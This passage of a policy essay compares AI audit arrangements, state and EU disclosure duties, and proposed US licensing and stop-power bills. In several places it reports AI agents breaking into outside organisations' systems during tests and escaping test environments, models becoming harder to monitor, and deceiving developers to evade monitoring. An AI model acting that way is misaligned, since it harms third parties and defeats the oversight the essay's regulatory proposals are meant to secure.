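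A regulator could avoid this by collecting a levy from all developers and assigning the auditors itself. Brundage and colleagues mention levies and also payment by insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk. But an insurer has no financial reason to care about losses above the limit of its policy. If it has insured a developer for $500 million, it loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion, and governments are most concerned about the largest harms. A levy therefore looks like the better choice, although there is little evidence on how either arrangement works in practice. Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend a payment model, but at level 3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

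Experts are scarce, and many of them own shares in the companies they would audit, which creates a further conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly but let other team members take part if they disclose their holdings. This exception is a response to the shortage, so a regulator should tighten the rule as the profession grows.

Auditors' liability requires a similar compromise. A non-profit with 30 staff could not take the work if it were liable for any harm a model later caused, or it would hedge every conclusion until it was useless. But without any liability, an auditor that carelessly approved a model would risk only its reputation. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, with consequences for negligent or misleading audits. An official who relies on an audit should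 also know whether the auditor could pay damages if it lost a lawsuit. Government testers are usually harder to sue, so inspectors or legislators have to oversee them.

These candidates can work together. A private firm could lead an audit and take responsibility for it, a non-profit could run the tests for deception, and a research centre with security clearance could handle the classified part. For closed models, this may currently be the only workable arrangement, because no single kind of auditor combines independence, clearance, skill and staff.

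### What the law requires and what companies have promised

The annual compliance audits that Illinois's SB 315 will require from 2028 can be only as precise as the safety plans they check, and Brundage and colleagues observe that companies' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify. Models can also change considerably between annual audits. OpenAI moved from GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 to GPT-6.2 Astra in December. Brundage and colleagues suggest annual or half-yearly reviews for slow-moving matters such as governance, a separate review for each major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of changes to the deployed system.

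Two California bills deal with auditors. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state and would let people report misconduct by them. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over harm. This protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, so the state would have to inspect the certifiers' work and withdraw approval from poor ones.

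The voluntary accord that technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 includes safety assessments by internal and external auditors. AP reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Internal auditors may know the company well, but Brundage and colleagues do not consider them independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance.

Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Unlike an annual auditor, an embedded evaluator could see models that never reach the public and watch the company make decisions. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share their assumptions. Where evaluators work matters less than who pays them,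 whether the company can remove them, and whether they can publish or warn the government without its consent. Anthropic's draft federal bill would at least require evaluators to report imminent risks.

### Reassurance without information

Critics of auditing can point to failures in other industries. Auditors approved the accounts of Enron and Wirecard before both companies collapsed. Boeing certified much of its own work on the 737 MAX, two of which then crashed. Brundage and colleagues discuss all three cases and describe a lasting gap in finance between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors promise. The same gap could easily arise with AI. An auditor might truthfully report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, and a minister or customer might take this to mean that the model is safe.

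An accurate audit can also cover the wrong model. A company may have a well-protected public product and a more capable internal model with few restrictions. An audit limited to released products would have missed the unreleased OpenAI model behind the attack on Hugging Face. The certificate from such an audit could still help the company in court or in bidding for government contracts. A weak audit might be worse than none, because people would take fewer precautions.

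Defenders reply that without auditors the public can only take the developer's word, and that outside testers have already found flaws that developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues would require each report to state its level of assurance, what the auditor did not examine, and which changes would invalidate its conclusion. They also want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason.

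Clear wording would help careful readers, but many people will only notice whether the company passed. The reply is therefore convincing only if auditors sometimes publish a bad result and keep their access. A regulator can check this by recording how often each auditor qualifies or refuses its approval, and by having a second team repeat a random sample of each auditor's work. If an auditor has approved every model it examined and the second team keeps finding problems, the regulator should stop accepting that auditor's reports.

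## Requiring developers to disclose

A disclosure duty obliges the developer to produce the information an auditor needs to check. The law has to settle what the developer reports, to whom, by when and in how much detail, what happens if the report is false or missing, and who may read it. If the developer publishes the report, customers, researchers and network defenders can act on it, but the developer will leave out whatever would help an attacker or a rival. A confidential filing can contain much more, but only the agency that receives it can respond, and only if it has the power and the staff.

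The United States had a federal reporting duty for less than fifteen months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their safety tests. The department proposed a rule in 2024 for quarterly reports but never finished it, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The current duties come from two states and the EU.

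### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish two kinds of document. The first is a safety framework, which describes how the developer sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside testers and how it secures unreleased weights. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

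The second document is a transparency report, due by the time a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A summary could meet this requirement without giving the number of attempts, the tools the model had or the scoring rule. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

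Two other kinds of report are confidential and exempt from the public records law. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From January 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals once a year.

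The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers stolen weights or loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed, and other harm only above the law's catastrophic-risk threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight, so even a very costly attack might not count if a human hacker directed it. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably have to qualify as this kind of deception, and lawyers could argue either way about whether it does.

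Missing or false reports can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can sue, and the law excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million in under half an hour, so the fine alone is unlikely to change its plans. Outsiders also can't easily tell when a report is false. The law therefore protects employees who work on these risks if they report violations or serious dangers to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally.

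The same penalty applies if a large developer breaks its own framework. For example, if the developer promises in its framework not to release any model above a certain cyber threshold without specified safeguards, releasing one without them would be unlawful, even if the developer reported the release truthfully. But the developer can weaken the framework. Read literally, the law would let it change the framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later, though leaving the old version on its website might count as a misleading statement.

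New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical, but the wording differs slightly in that *S. 8828* (New York State Senate) requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.

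The incident rules differ more. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. The clock starts once developers know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so they cannot gain time by delaying a formal finding. But New York defines an incident as California does, so the shorter deadline applies to the same small set of events. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write rules requiring further reports, so the state would not need another law to ask for the details that a summary leaves out.

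New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the office's costs. This is in substance a registration rather than a licence. The statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and the act gives the office no power to refuse one because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

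### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) to meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still comply with the Act in some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

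A signatory writes a "Model Report" before it puts a model on the EU market. By launch, it must give access to the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the signatory must justify why the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must include all relevant test results, with the scoring method and how testers drew out the model's abilities. It also describes its plans for developing the model further over the next six months.

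The AI Office receives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test and can ask for more. Random selection prevents the developer from showing only flattering examples, but five samples can easily miss occasional misbehaviour. If a model cheated in one attempt out of ten, five samples would include a cheating attempt only about 41% of the time. The office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one.

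The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it. An American company might therefore have to leave out results from classified US tests. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must submit an interim version without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding. Developers must also update the report when something materially undermines their justification, and usually at least every six months for their most capable models.

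The Code covers more incidents than the state laws, and its deadlines depend on the kind of harm. Once a developer knows that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer must file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

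The public gets much less than the EU regulator. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. California therefore gives the public a firmer right to a report than the EU does, though the report the EU regulator receives is far more useful.

### The Commission's powers and first steps

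Providers of new models have had these duties since August 2, 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*). The Commission gained its enforcement powers only on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be about $600 million.

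These powers let the AI Office act on the reports it receives, so the EU system is more than a disclosure duty. It is still not a licence, because a developer can release a model before the AI Office has approved, or even read, its report.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and covered safety, security and training methods (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies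 had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the companies' answers arrived on November 24 and that the Commission has imposed no penalty so far. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

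Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Some think it applies only to models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told journalists that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the duty could begin with the accident, and the regulator might have received no earlier report about the model. Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument because it also covers risks from a model's development, as KultureGeek points out. California's confidential summaries on internal use are meant to fill this gap, though the developer largely decides what goes into them.

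Staffing may limit enforcement as much as the law does. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### One model under both systems

Suppose a large developer finds on March 1, 2027 that its new model, with safeguards off, can take over a simulated company network without human help. The developer already uses the model internally. It adds filters and opens hosted access in California and the EU on April 1. On June 1 it learns that a customer has used the model to break into a hospital group, causing $40 million in damage but no injuries.

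| Date | The public and rivals | California's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1: test result | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing about the result |
| March 31: quarterly filing | Nothing | A confidential summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use | Nothing new |
| April 1: launch | A published summary of the risk assessment and its results, perhaps with redactions | The same published summary | The full Model Report, or an interim one with the reasons for going ahead |
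| April 22 | Perhaps a separate EU summary | Nothing new | The full report at the latest, if the office accepted a delay |
| June 6: five days after the developer learns of the attack | Nothing | Probably nothing, because the damage is too small and a person directed the attack | A first incident report |

For a month after the test, no hospital learns that it should prepare. On launch day the public may read that the model "reached our high cyber threshold and we have applied additional safeguards". A hospital's security team would want to know what kind of network the model defeated, how often and at what cost, but a summary does not have to include these details. The AI Office would have them on April 1 or within three weeks of it, when customers would already be using the model.

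Rivals learn on April 1 that a model can do this, which may encourage them to catch up, but they don't see the training methods and future plans in the Model Report. Developers would be much less frank about these if they had to publish them, which is a good reason to keep part of the filing confidential. That reason applies less to the number of attempts or the success rate, which a competitor could hardly use.

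### Late and disputed reports

When it passed SB 53, the California Legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, but it did not name any. Several cases from 2025 fit the description. Google opened access to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a safety document about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that it considered the first version "experimental". In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, and a spokesperson said it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. In the meantime, its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results.

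SB 53 would now rule out some of these explanations. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, with no general exception for experimental versions, so a frontier model released on the same terms as Gemini 2.5 Pro would need a report on the first day. OpenAI's explanation could still work, because the law applies only above a threshold of training compute, and developers often keep that figure secret. An outsider who suspects that a model is above the threshold may be unable to prove it.

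The first prominent dispute under the new law was about whether a developer had followed its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with High cyber capability. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards were meant for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that it was confident it had complied. Both readings relied on documents that OpenAI had written. Developers that write their own commitments have a reason to keep them vague, because violations of vague commitments are harder to prove.

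Developers can report an incident long after it happens and still meet every deadline, because the deadlines run from when they discover it. Anthropic disclosed in late July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported that those tests dated back to April. A developer with poor monitoring will discover incidents later and so may legally report them later.

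### Whether disclosure lets others act

Supporters argue that disclosure lets other people respond to danger without making the state a gatekeeper. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building evidence for later regulation, without freezing a technology of great economic and scientific value. The Midas Project's complaint shows how this can work. A small group with no official powers compared two public documents, found what it thought was a breach, and made OpenAI explain itself. It could not have done so if OpenAI had filed both documents in confidence. But the outcome still depended on the state, because only the attorney general could take the matter to court.

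Evidence for later regulation also has to be comparable. Each developer in California defines its own thresholds and chooses its own tests, so a legislator comparing their reports may not be able to tell which model is the most dangerous. Developers also have a reason to avoid testing for an ability, since they might then have a bad result to publish. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) found that SB 53 met the paper's ten principles for AI governance only partially or vaguely, and asked whether regulation centred on disclosure is adequate for catastrophic risk.

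The EU Code leaves developers less choice because it requires every signatory to assess specified risks, but the AI Office still relies mostly on what developers tell it. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, objects that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check compute figures and test results. The Commission already has the legal power to evaluate models itself, so building that capacity mainly requires money and staff.

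The most serious objection is that a developer can truthfully report that its model is dangerous and still release it. This is true in California unless the developer has broken its own framework. In the EU the Commission can intervene, but it may not receive the report until launch day, which is too late if the developer is publishing the model's weights. Requiring developers to file the report 30 days before launch would give defenders time to prepare, and any court or regulator with existing powers time to use them, without giving anyone a veto.

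The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require disclosure even earlier. Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities and incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovery, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours. In the example, federal officials would know about the model by March 8, more than three weeks before its launch. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, may also be expanded to cover more incident reporting, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill's Democratic sponsor is adding disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement, but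 her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

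## Requiring a licence before release

A developer under a disclosure duty can still release a model it has reported as dangerous, but under a licensing rule it would need the government's permission first. Two of the bills before Congress in December 2026 would require developers to put a model through a federal review or testing programme before deploying it. Most of the others would let the government stop a model only after finding a danger. All of the bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

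### The parts of a licence

A licensing law has to specify which act needs permission, such as training the model, using it inside the company, giving an outsider access or publishing the weights. Requiring permission at a later stage gives the agency more evidence but lets it prevent less harm. The law also has to specify which changes to a licensed model need new permission. If none do, a developer can license a modest version and add a dangerous ability in an update, but if all do, officials will have to review even bug fixes. Drafters often settle on "substantial modification" and leave an agency to define it.

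The law must also set out what the applicant has to show, and who loses if the evidence is unclear. Suppose it forbids releasing a model that can complete a certain attack more than 5% of the time, and the model has failed all ten attempts. If the agency has to prove that the model exceeds the limit, it can't refuse the licence, and the model can be released. If the developer has to prove that the model stays below the limit, the agency would refuse the licence, because a model with a true success rate of 26% could plausibly fail ten times in a row. The developer would need 59 independent failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%.

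A deadline for the agency to decide on an application means little unless the law says when the time limit begins to run. If the agency can reject an application as incomplete, it can protect itself from developers who file a few pages and wait for the deadline to pass. But it can also use that power to restart the count whenever it is behind.

The most important choice is whether a missed deadline by the agency counts as approval or refusal. Suppose the agency receives three applications a month but can finish only two reviews. If a missed deadline counts as approval, about 12 of the year's 36 models will be released without a completed review. If it counts as refusal, none will, but a developer that applies at the end of the year will wait about six months behind 12 other models.

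American drug approval shows how much this default can matter. Under a law of 1938, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stepped in. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. Since Congress reversed the default in 1962, companies have needed the FDA's approval to sell a new drug. But a company can still generally begin human trials of a new drug 30 days after filing unless the FDA objects.

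The permissive default thus applies to a small group under close observation, and the strict one to mass sale. A licence for AI models could work the same way. If the agency were late with its decision, the developer could offer hosted access to a limited group of customers, since it can withdraw that access later. The developer would have to wait for the decision before publishing the weights.

An agency that can only grant or refuse a licence will sometimes refuse a model that it would have accepted with restrictions. It therefore needs the power to attach conditions, such as keeping certain filters on, serving only customers whose identity the developer has checked, or renewing the licence after a year. These conditions work only when customers use the model through a hosted service.

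A developer that is refused a licence needs a way to challenge the decision. Legislators have to decide whether the developer can see the evidence behind it, which is difficult when the tests are classified. An appeal to someone outside the agency also corrects the agency's bias towards refusal, which arises because people blame officials for an accident with a model they approved, but rarely for the benefits lost when they hold a model back.

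The penalty has to exceed what a developer gains by releasing a model without a licence. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would cost it less than 2% of its revenue.

### Bills that would hold up a release

Of the pending bills, the American AI Security Act comes closest to requiring a licence. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on November 10, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, MeriTalk reports. Developers would have to give the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security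 clearances to replace a government review.

Because the developer could go ahead if the review ran late, the government would have to act to stop it. An NSA team that is still unsure on day 59 could let the deadline pass, or it could keep control by issuing a long list of precautionary recommendations. An agency that expects blame for an accident seems more likely to issue the list. If the NSA also decides whether the developer has carried out the recommendations, then after the first 60 days the bill works much like a licence requirement.

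The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers could not deploy an advanced AI system, including by releasing it as open source, unless they took part and gave the department whatever it requested, which could include the code, training data and weights. The bill does not require systems to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could lawfully release a model even after receiving a report that the model would help someone build a weapon.

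The testing programme would mainly gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on certification and licensing. The programme would also draw up options for dealing with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), including nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

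An older bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, contains a much fuller approval process. Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators from both parties introduced it in December 2024, and it lapsed weeks later when that Congress ended. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office would design an evaluation, the developer would run it and send in the results, and the office could then prohibit deployment if the developer had not sufficiently reduced the risk. The office would measure risk against what a person could do without access to any model the bill covers. This is a stricter version of marginal risk than comparing a new model with its competitors.

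| Part | American AI Security Act (2026) | Hawley and Blumenthal (2025) | Romney and others (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act that triggers the duty | First release, or deployment after a substantial modification | Any access outside the developer's custody, including open-source release | Any access outside the developer's custody, including open-source release |
| What the developer must do | Give the NSA access and generally carry out its recommendations | Take part in the programme and supply what it requests | Run the government's evaluation and submit the results |
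| What can block deployment | Recommendations not carried out | Failure to take part, whatever the tests find | Insufficiently reduced chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk |
| Deadline | 30 days, with one 30-day extension | None for finishing the tests | 90 days from the office's acceptance of the notice |
| If the government is late | The developer may deploy | A developer that has cooperated may deploy | The review section contains no automatic refusal |
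| Status in December 2026 | In two House committees | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee; not law | Lapsed in January 2025 |

Disputes under the Romney bill could also be long, even though every step has a deadline. A refused developer would get an explanation and could ask for a second review, which would have the same 90-day limit as the first. It could then appeal to the commerce secretary, who would have another 90 days. A developer that lost both reviews and won on appeal would have waited about 280 days, including five days for each notice but not the time it spent on repairs. The appeal would stay inside the department that had refused the model.

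A government can pressure developers without forbidding anything. In May, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring developers to pass a security review to be eligible for federal contracts, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. This would put a lot of pressure on companies that sell to the government but very little on those that publish weights for free.

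### Stop powers that leave release free

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains the most detailed power to stop a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, and it went to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). Developers would not need approval for their models, but the commerce secretary could order them to halt or restrict a model's development, internal use or deployment. An "imminent catastrophic risk" would justify an order, whether the risk is present or impending.

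Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on May 1 suspending a model, based on a preliminary judgement. Before that, the secretary would have had to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer would have until May 11 to ask for a hearing, in which the secretary would bear the burden of showing adequate evidence. If the developer asked on May 11, the secretary would have to decide by June 10. The provisional order would lapse on June 15 at the latest, so the secretary would need to issue a final order, with written findings, before then to keep the model suspended. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. The developer could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, but until it was issued, no court could review the provisional order except on constitutional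 claims. A developer whose model was wrongly suspended might therefore wait about six weeks before a court could review the suspension.

Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, about 18% of daily revenue for the company that takes in $20 billion a year. Individuals who wilfully defied one could face ten years in prison. An order could be narrow, for instance barring only some users or uses, or applying only while certain safeguards are missing.

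As with any power to stop a model, the model stays available if the secretary does nothing, and an order expires if the secretary fails to act on time after issuing it. The secretary could block a model before its release, but only if the secretary learned of the danger in time. The transparency report is not due until launch, so an earlier warning would have to come from a confidential filing on internal use or from an auditor. The largest developers would have to hire an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department, and an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary.

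Below that level, the auditor has little power. It judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk and recommends corrections, but the penalties in that part of the FRONTIER Act are for obstructing the audit or failing to report, not for rejecting the recommendations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, criticises it for letting the government see a great deal but act only on large events. The bill licenses the auditors rather than the models, so officials would judge the methods of a handful of audit firms instead of every release. This gives officials much less work, but it leaves the public dependent on the firms.

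Trahan published a revised outline on November 19. According to Broadband Breakfast, her version would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one, whereas the original bars states from placing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. A week later, she had still not released the bill text. The change would matter most if a state wanted to require a licence, because the original bill expressly rules out state approval requirements tied to catastrophic risk.

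Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their AI models, because a shutdown order is useless if the developer can't carry it out. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, says in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no current law guarantees this ability. Under the bill, defying an emergency order from the Department of Homeland Security could cost a company $20 million a day. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) notes that the bill also calls for graduated responses and for companies to preserve forensic records.

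In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and they could challenge a blocking decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about how much power the government should have. Without a text, it is unclear whether the bill would require developers to get a licence before releasing a model or let them release it unless the government blocked it.

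The draft bill Anthropic has offered to lawmakers gives officials the least power, because only a judge of the federal district court in Washington could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft bars every other federal agency and official from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

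Having a judge hear the evidence before an order takes effect better protects the developer against a hasty or political order. But a judge needs time to understand a cyber test, and a model that is already breaking into hospitals' computer systems can do a lot of damage in a weekend. The FRONTIER Act is right to let the government act first in an emergency and hold a quick hearing afterwards. Its ban on early judicial review is harder to defend. Congress could let a judge review a provisional order within days while the order stays in force.

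### What the new majorities have said

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. AP reported on December 4 that their leading ideas include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and transparency rules. Some lawmakers also want a kill switch. None of these proposals would require a licence, and AP found no consensus yet on what a final bill should contain.

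Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, wants his kill-switch bill passed before January and is drafting another bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposes a NIST-led process for testing and verifying models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

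Other proposals go further than licensing. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up an agency to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to break into secured systems, which some models have already shown, so the breadth of the ban would depend on how many of the bill's criteria a model has to meet. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, reportedly plans another bill that would prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

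President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, and the new majorities will need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. A narrow stop power with Republican sponsors is therefore more likely to become law than a licence requirement, at least until 2029.

### China and India

China runs the best-known permission system for AI. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider whose public service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. This is formally a filing rather than a licence, but in practice companies wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to accept it. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general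 public only at the end of August, once it had clearance. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 generative AI services.

The tests are mainly about content. A technical standard from February 2024 requires providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions and test models on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Models must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions they should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample they should answer. Western proposals could sensibly borrow the last requirement, since it prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. But much of the assessment is about political content, and a model could pass it and still be very good at finding software flaws.

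The measures probably do not cover publishing a model's weights. They apply to services that generate content for the public in China, and Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. A company that downloads a model and builds a public chatbot in China has to go through the process. The developer that uploaded the weights does not seem to need permission just to publish them, and Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their best models. The measures therefore do little to stop a dangerous model from spreading abroad.

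India's attempt to require permission before release lasted two weeks. On March 1, 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Days earlier, Google's Gemini had angered a minister with an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The advisory did not define an unreliable model, name the evidence a company should submit or set a deadline for the government to reply. Start-ups protested, lawyers doubted that an advisory could create such a duty, and the minister said that it was meant for large platforms. On March 15 the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and kept the advice on labelling. The episode is weak evidence about licensing, because the advisory prohibited release without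 permission but lacked nearly every other part of a licence.

### The argument for asking first

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument for strong regulation before release. It rests on three features of frontier models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, including after release. Developers can't reliably prevent a deployed model from causing harm, because users find ways around the safeguards. Capable models spread quickly through open-weight release, theft or imitation. If all of this is true, a fine after the harm has happened comes too late, since the harm may be very large and it may no longer be possible to withdraw the model.

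Anderljung and colleagues concluded that governments need a process for setting safety standards, a way to see what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the standards. They treated licences as one option for enforcement, along with penalties imposed by a regulator, and thought that licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023. Their argument therefore supports requiring a licence only above some level of danger. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, which makes it more plausible that some models have reached that level, though a company's own rating does not determine where the law should set the threshold.

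Gottheimer makes the case more briefly in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), calling the June order a step in the right direction but objecting that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". The largest developers have cooperated so far, which weakens his argument somewhat. But a voluntary system is most likely to fail when a developer has a bad test result and a planned launch date, which is the situation a licence is meant to address.

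### How far the comparison with drugs goes

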